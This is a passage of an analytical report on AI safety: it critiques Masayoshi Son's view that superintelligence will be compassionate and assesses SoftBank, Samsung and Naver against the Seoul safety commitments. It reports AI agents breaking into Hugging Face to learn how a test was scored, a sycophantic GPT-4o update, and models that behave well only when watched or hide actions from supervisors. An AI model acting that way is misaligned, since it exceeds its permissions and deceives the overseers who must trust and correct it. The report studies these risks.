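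Son's argument about feelings does not show that greater intelligence brings compassion. Dogs have feelings without much intelligence, which suggests that feelings do not simply increase with intelligence. Feelings also include rage, envy and fear, and Son has not explained why a superintelligence's feelings would lead to compassion instead of one of these. He is frightened of the people he imagines with nuclear bombs, even though they have human feelings and human intelligence. Signs of feeling in a chatbot are also weak evidence of benevolence, because a chatbot can sound warm while telling people what pleases them at the expense of what helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model in which Son had seen the beginnings of emotion, because the update had made it flatter its users.

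Some philosophers would defend a version of Son's view. They think reason can discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, so a sufficiently rational mind would find out that cruelty is wrong and act accordingly. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Most people would find his preference irrational, even if he plans flawlessly. If they are right, reason can criticise goals as well as methods, and a very rational AI might give up the goal of raising SoftBank's asset value by any means.

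Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in this fuller sense. That seems right as far as it goes, since a company that trains an AI to trade shares rewards it for good trades and has no particular reason to check whether the AI's goals make sense. A system might also gain moral insight only after it had done great harm.

There is another problem, which I find more troubling for Son than the others.

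The correct morality might not favour humans. A superintelligence that worked it out might conclude that land able to feed 1.4 million people would do more good if it held a data centre full of happy digital minds. Moral convergence supports Son's case only if moral truth exists, which philosophers still dispute, and only if any sufficiently intelligent machine would act on it and the results would be good for humans.

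The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. A kind superintelligence is possible too. Whether anyone builds one depends on how AI acquires its goals, so Son's remark about nurture is more useful here than his remarks about intelligence.

### What AI learns from people

The word "nurtured" describes something real about present AI, though having a creator does not guarantee gratitude. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which contains a great deal of moral thought. They then reward it for the kinds of answers people prefer. A model made this way has learned human ideas of harm, fairness and promising, and its goals are not drawn at random from everything logically possible. Today's chatbots will usually refuse to help someone poison a neighbour, for example. This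 is the best argument for Son's optimism, and it does not require compassion to emerge from a large number of neurons.

Son's case falls short of guaranteeing that a superintelligence would be benevolent. A model has to understand kindness to predict what a kind person would say, but it could understand kindness without being kind, as a con man does. Reviewers can reward only the behaviour they see, so training may produce a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched. Human writing also describes how people treat less intelligent animals, including how they keep some fish as pets but catch and eat far more.

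In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored a test. Humans had built and trained the agents, which needed no food and showed no obvious wish to hurt anyone. The incident is good evidence that human nurture does not yet guarantee good conduct, and that agents can do damage as a step towards another goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

The agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. They were taking a hacking test, which may have drawn out actions that ordinary work would not, and a far more intelligent system might better understand what its developers wanted. Son could say that these agents were still foolish. But then nobody can check his claim until a superintelligence exists, and if the claim is wrong, anyone who relied on it will find out too late.

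In the October 2026 podcast, Son said that developers must teach agents what is wrong. This fits his point about nurture but is hard to reconcile with the idea that kindness comes with intelligence, since then nobody would have to teach it.

### Life as a pet

Suppose Son is right, and a superintelligence treats people as good owners treat their pets. Even good owners decide where their pets live, what they eat, whether they breed and when a vet puts them down, and the pets have no say. Humans in that position would have permanently lost control of their society, which is an extreme risk even if everyone is healthy and content. Son's reassurance to President Lee therefore describes an outcome that worries safety researchers.

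Son may not regard it as a loss. He told shareholders in 2024 that ASI and robots would take care of most of what people need, and that it would be better if people could be happy between being born crying and dying crying. His 2026 letter instead describes ASI as "a tool, a colleague, and a partner". Son has not explained how ASI could be a tool that people control if people are also like its pet fish.

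### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

Son has a large financial stake in superintelligence turning out well, or at least in other people expecting it to. When he wrote in 2025 that he was "staking everything on the world of ASI", SoftBank had committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI. It has since invested about twice that amount. Gains in the value of its OpenAI stake lifted SoftBank's net income to ¥1.83 trillion, or $11.6 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026). If governments came to believe that superintelligence would probably be hostile, they might restrict OpenAI's work, and SoftBank could lose a lot of money.

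Son's financial stake does not make his arguments wrong. The protein argument fails because hunger is not the only reason to harm someone, and it would fail no matter who made it. The stake matters more where Son offers confidence instead of a reason, as when he told shareholders that ASI would protect people. Listeners cannot check that confidence, and SoftBank benefits if they share it, so they should give it less weight than they would give the same claim from someone with nothing to gain.

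The dates count somewhat in Son's favour. He was already predicting a compassionate ASI at a meeting in June 2024, before SoftBank had bought into OpenAI, so the stake did not create the belief. He told the same meeting that he had been ready to invest ¥1 trillion in OpenAI, but that Sam Altman had chosen Microsoft's money instead. But SoftBank already owned most of the chip designer Arm, which made up more than half the value of its holdings and stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI.

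### Whether SoftBank has made wisdom a rule

Son's requirement that ASI be wise would carry more weight if there were a way to tell whether an AI met it. In his letters, Son does not say how to measure wisdom, who would judge it, or what SoftBank would do about a system that lacked it. SoftBank Group's *Message from Chairman & CEO*, an undated statement on the company's website, repeats the requirement in nearly the same words and adds no test.

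SoftBank does have policies on AI. In April 2024 its parent company, SoftBank Group, made "Responsible AI" one of three priority issues, alongside climate change and human capital, according to its *Update on Material Issues Relating to Sustainability*. The stated goal is to establish "an appropriate AI governance structure", which doesn't specify what the rules would be.

SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms company, has the more detailed rules. Its ethics policy states that technology should never cause people "grief or suffering", in SoftBank's unofficial English translation. The board has endorsed the policy, and SoftBank has added internal regulations, guidelines and a check sheet. The company vets AI services according to their level of risk and trains employees through a yearly online course and workshops. According to SoftBank Group, the policy applied to 88 of SoftBank Corp.'s group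 companies by 31 October 2025.

These measures could well catch a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that leaks customers' data. But they apply to the telecoms company and its own group, while the parent holds its OpenAI shares through a separate investment fund. They do not appear to cover OpenAI, which Son expects to supply the intelligence for ASI.

An investor can also set conditions, and SoftBank has done so. Under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, SoftBank would have reduced its investment from up to $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its corporate structure in time. When SoftBank Group announced the next $30 billion in February 2026, it referred to "customary closing conditions". None of the conditions it has described concern wisdom or empathy, though the contracts may contain safety terms it has not disclosed.

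As a minority shareholder, SoftBank has limited influence over OpenAI's strategy, according to Envalith's summary of SoftBank's risk disclosures. But investors have the most influence before they pay. Before paying an installment, SoftBank could have required outside evaluators to confirm that OpenAI's agents kept to their limits even when the agents believed nobody was watching. It paid the last installment in the same month as Son's warning in Kyoto.

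## What did Naver and Samsung promise in Seoul, and has Samsung kept its promise?

Naver and Samsung have gone further than Son in saying what they would do about a dangerous AI. In Seoul in May 2024, both promised not to develop or deploy an AI model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Samsung published a safety framework on time but set no such limits in it, so it has not kept the promise as written. Its best defence is that it makes no AI powerful enough for the promise to cover. That defence is fairly strong for Samsung's own models but weaker for the phones it sells with other companies' AI.

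### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight numbered clauses in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under clause I, companies must assess a model's risks across its whole life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company that tests only finished models could therefore say that earlier tests were not appropriate in its case. Companies should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations.

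Under Clause II, companies must set risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. They must also explain how they chose these thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close their models are to crossing them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of what companies had published by that March, includes an example from Anthropic. One of its thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic planned to test for this by comparing what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the internet as it was in 2023, given money and up to a year.

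Clause III requires companies to say how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy).

Clause IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company can add safeguards, test again and go ahead if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough. If no safeguard works, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company makes these judgements itself, and it could set the threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. The text offers only modest protection against this, by calling for thresholds that someone could check and for public reasons when a company changes its approach.

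In the remaining clauses, the companies promise to keep improving their methods (V), assign roles and resources (VI), tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information (VII), and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII). A separate passage lists good practices, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

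The text does not define "severe" or mention loss of control. A company could satisfy every clause with a framework about biological weapons alone, although The Korea Times summarised the text as a promise about AI beyond human control. The clauses also apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and Samsung's defence depends on this definition.

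### Who signed, and what happens if they break the promise

The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Naver and Samsung were the only Korean companies among them, and no Japanese company signed. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four names, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) identified the four as the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The official web page for the commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has not changed since then.

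These commitments are voluntary, and the text names no inspector, court or penalty to enforce them. A company that ignores them risks criticism, perhaps including from the two governments that announced it as a signatory. Several supporters quoted in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), expected laws to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

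*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The law firm Freshfields took a more favourable view of voluntary promises, noting that they have long been used to govern new technology and that American companies accepted a set of AI principles from the White House in 2023. Such promises work best when outsiders can tell whether a company has kept them, so it matters whether Samsung's framework contains anything they can check.

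### The business pledge of the following day

On 22 May, 14 companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The six Korean signatories were Naver, Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and Cisco joined in August, according to *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), a copy of the text kept by the Japanese academic project "The World and Japan" Database. Eight of the 14, including Naver and Samsung, had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

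The pledge has three parts: responsible development, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI. In the first, companies promise internal policies to identify and evaluate risks, feed test results back into development, and "monitor and respond to AI safety incidents". They also promise to work on watermarks for AI-generated content. In the second, they promise to keep investing in "state-of-the-art" AI, work with small companies and train specialists. The third includes support for developing countries and services for vulnerable groups.

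The pledge sets no thresholds and specifies no circumstance in which a company would have to stop. It does not distinguish severe risks from ordinary ones, set a deadline or require anyone to publish a framework. A company could keep the pledge by running a competent programme against biased or inaccurate chatbots, and many of the promises in it would be good for business anyway.

The pledge that LG, Kakao, SK Telecom and KT signed recognises the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process and a United Nations resolution. Its signatories say they will work to ensure responsible AI development "in line with these initiatives". It would be a stretch to read this as a promise to halt a dangerous model, because the efforts the pledge goes on to list, such as safety research and cooperation, do not include halting.

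The Korean government presented the pledge as part of a wider programme of safety, innovation and inclusion. Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reports that Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, told the forum that safety was crucial to lasting in the global market. Right after the announcement, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in a keynote speech that governments should regulate applications of AI but not the technology itself. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments take nearly the opposite approach, since their thresholds apply to a model's capabilities before anyone has built an application with it.

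### What Samsung's chairman told the summit

Lee Jae-yong spoke to the summit by video on the evening of 21 May, the day Samsung's name appeared on the commitments. In the press accounts, he came closest to discussing danger when he spoke of minimising misuse and maximising benefits. *Samsung to prioritize safe and inclusive AI, says Lee Jae-yong* (진, 2024) also quotes him as calling AI "a very unique opportunity" and saying it was essential to use it responsibly. He promised that Samsung would help establish international standards.

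The longest account of the speech, Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, shows that he spent much of it on other subjects. He said Samsung supported engineers and educated young people to reduce technological inequality. He mentioned its low-power chips, which help other companies run AI services with less money and energy. He also said Samsung would use AI to make its products easier for everyone to use.

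Lee Jae-yong does not mention thresholds, halting a model or the document Samsung had just signed in either account of his speech. This is partly because the organisers had added innovation and inclusion to safety, the theme of the first summit, in Britain, and he addressed all three. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, used his speech mainly to argue for AI models that understand local cultures, but he also said Naver would publish a safety framework the next month. The reports of Lee Jae-yong's speech contain no comparable promise from Samsung.

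### Samsung's five pages

Samsung announced its five-page *AI Safety Framework* in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Samsung describes it as a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or a television instead of on a remote server. It starts by listing risks to users' privacy, risks to the system's reliability and risks from malicious attacks.

The framework has two main processes. The first, data and model governance, covers the data Samsung uses to train its models. Employees plan what data they need, monitor how they collect it, then verify and register it. They record its details on a "data card" and similar details of each model on a "model card". They also keep a checklist of safety principles and assess each model for fairness, transparency and accountability.

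In the second process, Samsung tests the models on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and its red team attacks them. The work has four phases. First, the evaluators meet the developers to work out how someone might attack the model. Second, they choose suitable benchmarks and comparison models and design hostile tests. Third, they run the tests, both by hand and automatically, in an environment cut off from the live product. Fourth, they write a report, the developers choose a remedy, and the evaluators test again.

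This is a sensible way to catch a model that insults people or leaks their messages, but Samsung would not necessarily learn from it that a model was too dangerous to release. The evaluators compare the model with others, and a model can do as well as its rivals even if all of them give useful advice on making a nerve agent. The framework also does not specify what score would be unacceptable.

### How the framework compares with the commitments

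The table sets the framework beside each promise. It treats the commitments as applying to Samsung in full, which Samsung could dispute.

| Commitment | What Samsung's framework contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on severe risks before the Paris summit | A framework, announced in February 2025, on the general safety of on-device AI | Partly |
| I. Assess risks across a model's life | Periodic evaluation during development and use, but no severe risks by name | Partly |
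| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nothing | No |
| III. Say how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Possible remedies such as retraining, but no level to stay below and nothing on protecting weights | Barely |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | No condition for halting | No |
| V. Keep improving the methods | Updates to processes as laws and regulations change | Partly |
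| VI. Assign roles and resources | An operational team, and an AI Strategy Team that manages safety processes | Mostly |
| VII. Be open about how the company carries this out | A public description of the process, with no promise to publish results | Partly |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play | Nothing | No |

Samsung could most reasonably contest the judgement on clause IV. The framework lists "selecting a more safe model to deploy" among the remedies developers might choose after a bad test. A team that did this would not deploy the unsafe model, which is what the clause is meant to achieve. But the framework offers this as an option beside retraining, and doesn't cover the case where no safer model is available. A team could also retrain the model, see some improvement and release it without breaking any rule in the framework's five pages.

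Samsung would do slightly better if its other documents counted. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page last updated on 26 June 2026, lists the risks for which Samsung tests its generative AI. Most are familiar, such as leaks of personal information and bias, but the list ends with "dangerous information". That could well include instructions for making weapons, so Samsung may already test for one kind of extreme misuse. On a companion page, *AI Ethics*, Samsung says it strives to prevent risks "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose". To do that, it would need to define levels of risk, and it has not published any.

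Samsung could easily have met clause VIII, because the words "if at all" allow a company to comply by stating that no outsiders take part. Samsung's framework doesn't address whether they do, which suggests that Samsung didn't work through the commitments one by one when writing it.

### Which promise Samsung says it kept

Samsung's own account also suggests this. Samsung writes on its ethics page that it joined the Business Pledge at the Seoul summit, and that in February 2025 it "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing the framework. Samsung (2026) makes the same claim in its sustainability report for the year. Neither passage mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

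The claim is odd because the Business Pledge did not require a published framework and does not mention Paris. The requirement to publish a framework by the Paris summit comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung seems to have met the Commitments' deadline but credited the Pledge. This may be an honest mistake, since the company signed two similar-sounding documents in two days and whoever wrote the web page may have known about only one. It may also be deliberate, because the framework fits the Pledge well but the Commitments badly. The documents don't show which explanation is right, but either way a reader of Samsung's pages would not learn that the company had promised to halt a dangerous model.

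METR understood the framework differently. In its March 2025 comparison, it counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies, including Naver. It mentioned Samsung only in a footnote, alongside IBM, as a company that had published a similar document in response to the Seoul commitments.

METR did not explain why it left Samsung out of the twelve. The missing thresholds cannot be the whole reason, because two other signatories, Cohere and Nvidia, made the list without them. By METR's count, only nine of the twelve policies had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Cohere's and Nvidia's policies had none of these. But Nvidia's document at least lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks of frontier models, while Samsung's framework mentions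 no danger on that scale.

### Whether Samsung has a frontier model to govern

Samsung could answer all of this by saying that, as a maker of phones and refrigerators, it may have no model that meets the definition of frontier AI. It would make little sense to demand a plan for halting a model with very limited abilities.

The evidence about Samsung's current models supports this defence. In November 2026 the website SammyGuru found a list of them in test code for One UI 9.5, the next version of Samsung's phone software. According to TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026), they include Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and several versions of GaussA 30B. By the usual naming convention, "30B" means 30 billion parameters and "E2B" means about 2 billion effective parameters. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which trails the American leaders, has 25 times as many parameters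 as the largest of these Samsung models.

Samsung hasn't confirmed what the names mean, and Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) warns that code in a test version does not mean a tool is ready for users. TecStudio also lists two models that run on servers, Galaxy AI Agent v1 and Galaxy AI Bixby Work v1. Their names don't indicate their size, but nothing in the list looks like a frontier model.

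The defence is weaker for the period when Samsung wrote the framework. In November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, Samsung announced Gauss2 in three sizes. The smallest, Compact, was for devices, while Balanced and Supreme ran in the cloud. Samsung said these two equalled or surpassed leading open-source models on key measures, including coding and answers in several languages. Samsung had also upgraded its coding assistant to Gauss2, and about 60 percent of the software developers in its device division were using the assistant. Balanced and Supreme were probably not frontier models either, since the best models at the time were not open-source. But they were the most capable models Samsung had, and a framework for on-device AI does not clearly cover them. Samsung does write in the framework that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment, so it may test its cloud models in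 the same way. If a Samsung model ever becomes dangerous, it will probably be one that runs on a server, because phones have too little memory for the largest models.

Samsung also sells a great deal of AI that other companies make. It planned to have Google's Gemini on 800 million mobile devices in 2026, twice as many as the year before, according to Finance.ua's *Samsung удвоит количество устройств с ИИ в 2026 году*, which relays a Reuters interview with co-chief executive T.M. Roh. The test menu that SammyGuru found also offers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, probably so engineers can compare them. The commitments apply to the deployment of "models or systems", so an assistant on a Samsung phone could count as a frontier system if it ran on a frontier model, even one that Samsung did not train.

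Google has signed the same commitments and has its own framework, so Samsung can fairly leave it to Google to assess whether Gemini could help a terrorist. But Google does not decide everything about how the model works inside a phone. Under clause I, companies should consider the context in which people will use a model, and Samsung is developing agents that read information from several apps and act on it. A model that is safe in a chat window may do more harm when it can also open someone's messages.

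Samsung's largest contribution to frontier AI is high-bandwidth memory, the fast chips that sit beside AI processors in data centres. The commitments don't cover companies that supply chips for other people's models. In the sustainability report, Samsung's chief executives credit AI with an "explosive increase" in demand for semiconductors. They put operating profit for the first three months of 2026 at 57.2 trillion won, more than the 43.6 trillion won the company earned in all of 2025.

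Even if Samsung has never had a frontier model, it could have published a single page stating that none of its models was close to the frontier, naming the abilities that would change this, and promising not to release a model with those abilities until it had safeguards that worked. Such a threshold places few restrictions on a company whose models are far below it. Naver's models also trail those of the American leaders, but its June 2024 framework covers both loss of control and weapons misuse, and METR found that it includes a condition for halting deployment.

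A very literal reading of the definition would also exempt most of the 20 signatories, because only a few companies have a model that matches the most advanced at any given time. Those signatories would have promised nothing, and it's hard to see why the two governments would have wanted their names. The more natural reading is that companies were saying what they would do if they reached the frontier. If so, Samsung still has to publish a threshold and a rule for stopping, though the omission has probably done no harm so far.

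### No revised framework in 2026

Samsung does not appear to have revised the framework since February 2025. Its ethics page still links to a document of the same name, and the 2026 sustainability report describes the same two processes and four supporting components. The report adds a few details, such as a company-wide standard for safety checks and assessments of how AI affects people's fundamental rights, but contains no risk threshold or condition for halting. Naver published a second version of its framework in July 2026.

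Samsung has given more attention to who supervises the work. Its AI Governance Council brings together the AI Strategy Team, the research division and the compliance team. The council sends important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive, according to the ethics page, or to a board committee, according to the sustainability report. These accounts may both be true. A board committee would be the natural place to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model, but Samsung hasn't said which findings the council must escalate.

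In the same sustainability report, Samsung does set some limits that outsiders can check. It aims to have no serious workplace accidents by 2030, and its device division aims for net zero emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by the same year.

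## How does Naver's safety framework work, and what did the 2026 version change?

Naver's first safety framework, from June 2024, covers loss of control and misuse. It sets a timetable for checking the most advanced models and describes a kind of system that Naver should not release. The second version, from July 2026, is a better guide to running a search engine or a shopping service safely, but it leaves out loss of control, the timetable and the ban on release. The two documents don't show whether Naver still carries out the 2024 checks.

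### Two risks, defined in strong terms

Naver published the first version of its safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The framework was the first of its kind in South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. Naver now calls that version ASF Beta.

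NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which Naver says goes far beyond the effects of today's automation. A company replacing its call centre with chatbots would therefore not count, but a country whose citizens could no longer overrule the AI systems running its power grid and courts would be much closer.

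Misuse means using AI to develop "hazardous biochemical weapons", or otherwise using a system against its original purpose. The second half of that definition is broad enough to cover a student who gets a shop's customer service bot to write his essay, so the definition alone does not separate extreme risks from minor ones.

Two months later, in a blog post of 19 August, Naver described both risks more mildly (NAVER, 2024). It gave disinformation and scams as its examples of misuse, and warned that people might give too much power to very intelligent AI or leave decisions to it altogether. In the post, people lose control by handing it over, whereas the framework also raises the fear that AI systems "could spiral out of human control". Naver's training courses on the safe use of AI might make people less willing to hand over decisions, but they would do nothing about a system that resists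 correction.

### The scale for loss of control

Naver sorts AI into three levels to deal with loss of control. "Hyperscale" AI is the lowest level and has no assessment schedule. "Frontier" AI has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years, and Naver aims to assess it every three months. "Future" AI does not exist yet, so Naver has put off deciding how often to assess it.

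Naver assesses a frontier system before the three months are up if its performance grows sixfold. Performance is hard to measure on a single scale, so Naver uses the amount of computing used in training as an indicator. A developer that quadruples its training computing every year would take more than 15 months to reach a sixfold increase, and would already have done five quarterly assessments by then. The sixfold rule therefore matters mainly when a company makes a sudden jump, for example by training its next model on a far larger cluster of chips. The rule could miss a model that improves without extra training, perhaps because engineers let it reason for longer before it answers.

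It is unclear which level Naver's own models belong to. In one sentence of the August blog post, the company called HyperCLOVA X both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model. If it is frontier AI, Naver should have assessed it about eight times between the two versions of the framework, whereas the schedule requires no assessments of hyperscale AI. The hyperscale label fits Naver's definitions better, because HyperCLOVA X trails the American leaders.

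Naver writes that it looks for "signs of alarm" in its assessments, but the framework does not name a test, a result that would count as alarming, or a step that would follow. Its engineers could, for instance, check whether a model can copy itself to another computer or hide its actions from the people supervising it. Even without a stated pass mark, a quarterly check gives engineers a regular chance to notice problems.

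### The matrix for misuse

Naver manages misuse by sorting systems into four categories, based on whether they have a general or a special purpose and how much they need safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release the system and monitor it | Hold it back until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open it only to authorised users | Do not deploy it |

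Naver gives developing biochemical materials as one example of a special purpose, so a drug company's chemists might get access to a system that the public could not use.

Naver's other wording is softer than "Do not deploy". The framework introduces this case with the words "In theory", and in its launch press release Naver wrote that it would withhold systems needing extensive safety measures, whatever their purpose, until it had reduced their risks. Under that wording, a dangerous chemistry model could eventually go on sale, whereas the matrix would allow this only if someone judged that the model no longer had a high need for guardrails and moved it to another cell.

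The matrix also applies only to misuse, and only to decisions about release. On a plain reading, its ban would not cover a model that showed signs of escaping human control, and Naver could keep developing a model that it had decided not to release. The ban is the framework's only stopping rule, and loss of control is the risk that Naver defines in the gravest terms.

The safety tests Naver described in 2024 mostly address more ordinary problems than extreme misuse. Its red team regularly attacked HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, factual errors and copyright. In April 2024 the company held a contest in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas. The closest of these to extreme misuse was cyberattacks. The three datasets Naver lists in the framework, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, deal with sensitive questions and social bias in Korean. A test for illegal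 content might catch some questions about weapons, but tests in the areas Naver names would not measure how much a model could help someone build one.

Under ASF Beta, teams first discuss risks at the Future AI Center, which Naver opened in January 2024. A working group then decides which issues to raise with the board, and the board makes the final decision through its risk management committee. The board can therefore stop a dangerous system only if the working group tells it about the danger.

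### What ASF 2.0 covers

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (7 July 2026) starts from the harm a service might do instead of from a model's abilities. It identifies three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and the prevention of unjust discrimination). Pairing each group with each value gives nine kinds of risk. If a health service told a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, for example, the harm would fall under the life and physical safety of users. It is unclear what life and physical safety means for an ecosystem, though Naver may mean the safety of the people who work in it.

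Naver then decides how much care a service needs, first by checking whether it belongs to a "special domain", meaning an area of high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act. If a special-domain service is likely to have a high impact, Naver assesses that impact before launch and keeps evaluating the service's safety afterwards. Special-domain services with a low impact and general services with a high expected impact need suitable safety measures in advance. For general services, Naver treats a broad scope of use as a sign of greater impact. A general service with few uses and a low impact gets measures suited to its context, and Naver deals with problems after launch.

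In a safety evaluation, Naver checks whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, then decides whether it meets the company's safety standards. ASF 2.0 contains neither those standards nor a rule for what happens when a service fails, though presumably Naver would not launch a service unchanged after it failed. Naver also promises to label AI-generated material that users could mistake for real content and to give users ways to report problems.

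Naver puts all this into practice through a review called CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations). The original CHEC, from 2022, covered ethics, and Naver has now added safety. Teams building a service work with the company's safety specialists from planning through post-launch evaluation. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver used CHEC 2.0 at every stage of designing and launching its AI Tab, unveiled in June 2026.

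Those specialists belong to the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. ASF 2.0 has three layers of oversight. Service teams carry out the rules, the Center and the risk management working group supervise and support them, and the board makes the final decisions. Naver writes that the Center "maintains its independence", but the framework doesn't give it the power to block a launch.

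| | ASF Beta (June 2024) | ASF 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of assessment | AI systems, by capability and purpose | AI services, by area of use and impact |
| Loss of control | One of two named risks | No such category |
| Misuse | A named risk, with biochemical weapons as the main example | The 2024 risks, reworked as risks within services, with no mention of weapons |
| Timing | Every three months for frontier AI | From the planning of a service until after its launch |
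| Capability trigger | Sixfold growth in performance | None |
| Strictest outcome | "Do not deploy" | Impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards |
| Economic loss and discrimination | Discrimination only, through tests and datasets | Both, as protected values |
| Services that combine several models | Not covered | Covered |
| Final decision | Board | Board |

### Naver's reasons for the change

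Naver says it adopted the new approach partly because it is putting AI into its existing services, such as search and shopping. The same model may need different safeguards in different services, since a wrong answer about a film matters less than a wrong answer about a medicine. Naver also notes that in 2024 a single large model typically handled every request, while a service may now combine several models, some from other companies. Two models that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example if one reads a customer's messages and the other can spend her money. Naver also cites the AI Basic Act as a reason for the change.

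Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented the framework at a forum in Seoul on 8 July. Lee quotes him as saying the challenge had expanded "beyond simply making a single model safe" to designing services for tens of millions of people.

These are good reasons to add a review of services, but they do not explain why Naver left out the checks on models, which are still needed. The Korean original of NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) already defined "AI systems" as including both models and services, so Naver could have written detailed rules for services without dropping anything. Its point about outside models is a reason to keep the old checks, because a service built on another company's model may be more capable than anything Naver has made.

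Naver has explained why it turned to services, but ASF 2.0 gives no reason for omitting loss of control. Naver may have decided that its own models are too weak to disempower humanity, which would be a reasonable view. However, companies that signed the Seoul commitments promise to explain changes of approach publicly, according to the text that AGORA reproduces.

Naver may address loss of control again under another name. At the end of ASF 2.0, it writes that AI agents have begun to "autonomously reason and act" within limits that users set, and that it will examine risks that need new definitions. An agent that ignored those limits would be a minor example of loss of control.

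### Whether the 2024 assessments continue

Some evidence suggests that Naver has kept the quarterly assessments. Its website still carried the 2024 document in August 2026, and that copy names the AI Safety Center as its manager. The Center did not exist until March 2026, so someone must have revised the document after that. The revised copy keeps the three-month schedule, the sixfold rule and the "Do not deploy" cell from the version that NAVER (2024) posted on its blog on 7 August 2024. Naver would have had little reason to put a new department in charge of rules it had abandoned.

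Other evidence suggests that ASF 2.0 replaced them. "Beta" usually means a trial version, and Lee describes ASF 2.0 as an update of the original. Naver does not mention the quarterly schedule in the new text or explain how the two documents fit together. It could also have put the Center's name on the old document only because the Center now looks after the company's safety documents.

It seems somewhat more likely that the 2026 framework replaced the earlier one, because a company rarely leaves its strictest rules out of a new edition if it still wants staff to follow them. But the evidence is thin. Neither framework reports the results of a quarterly assessment, so a gap in published results can't show whether the checks stopped. Naver says it also shares its safety work in an *AI Safety Progress Report*, which could confirm whether the old rules still apply.

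### A shopping agent under both versions

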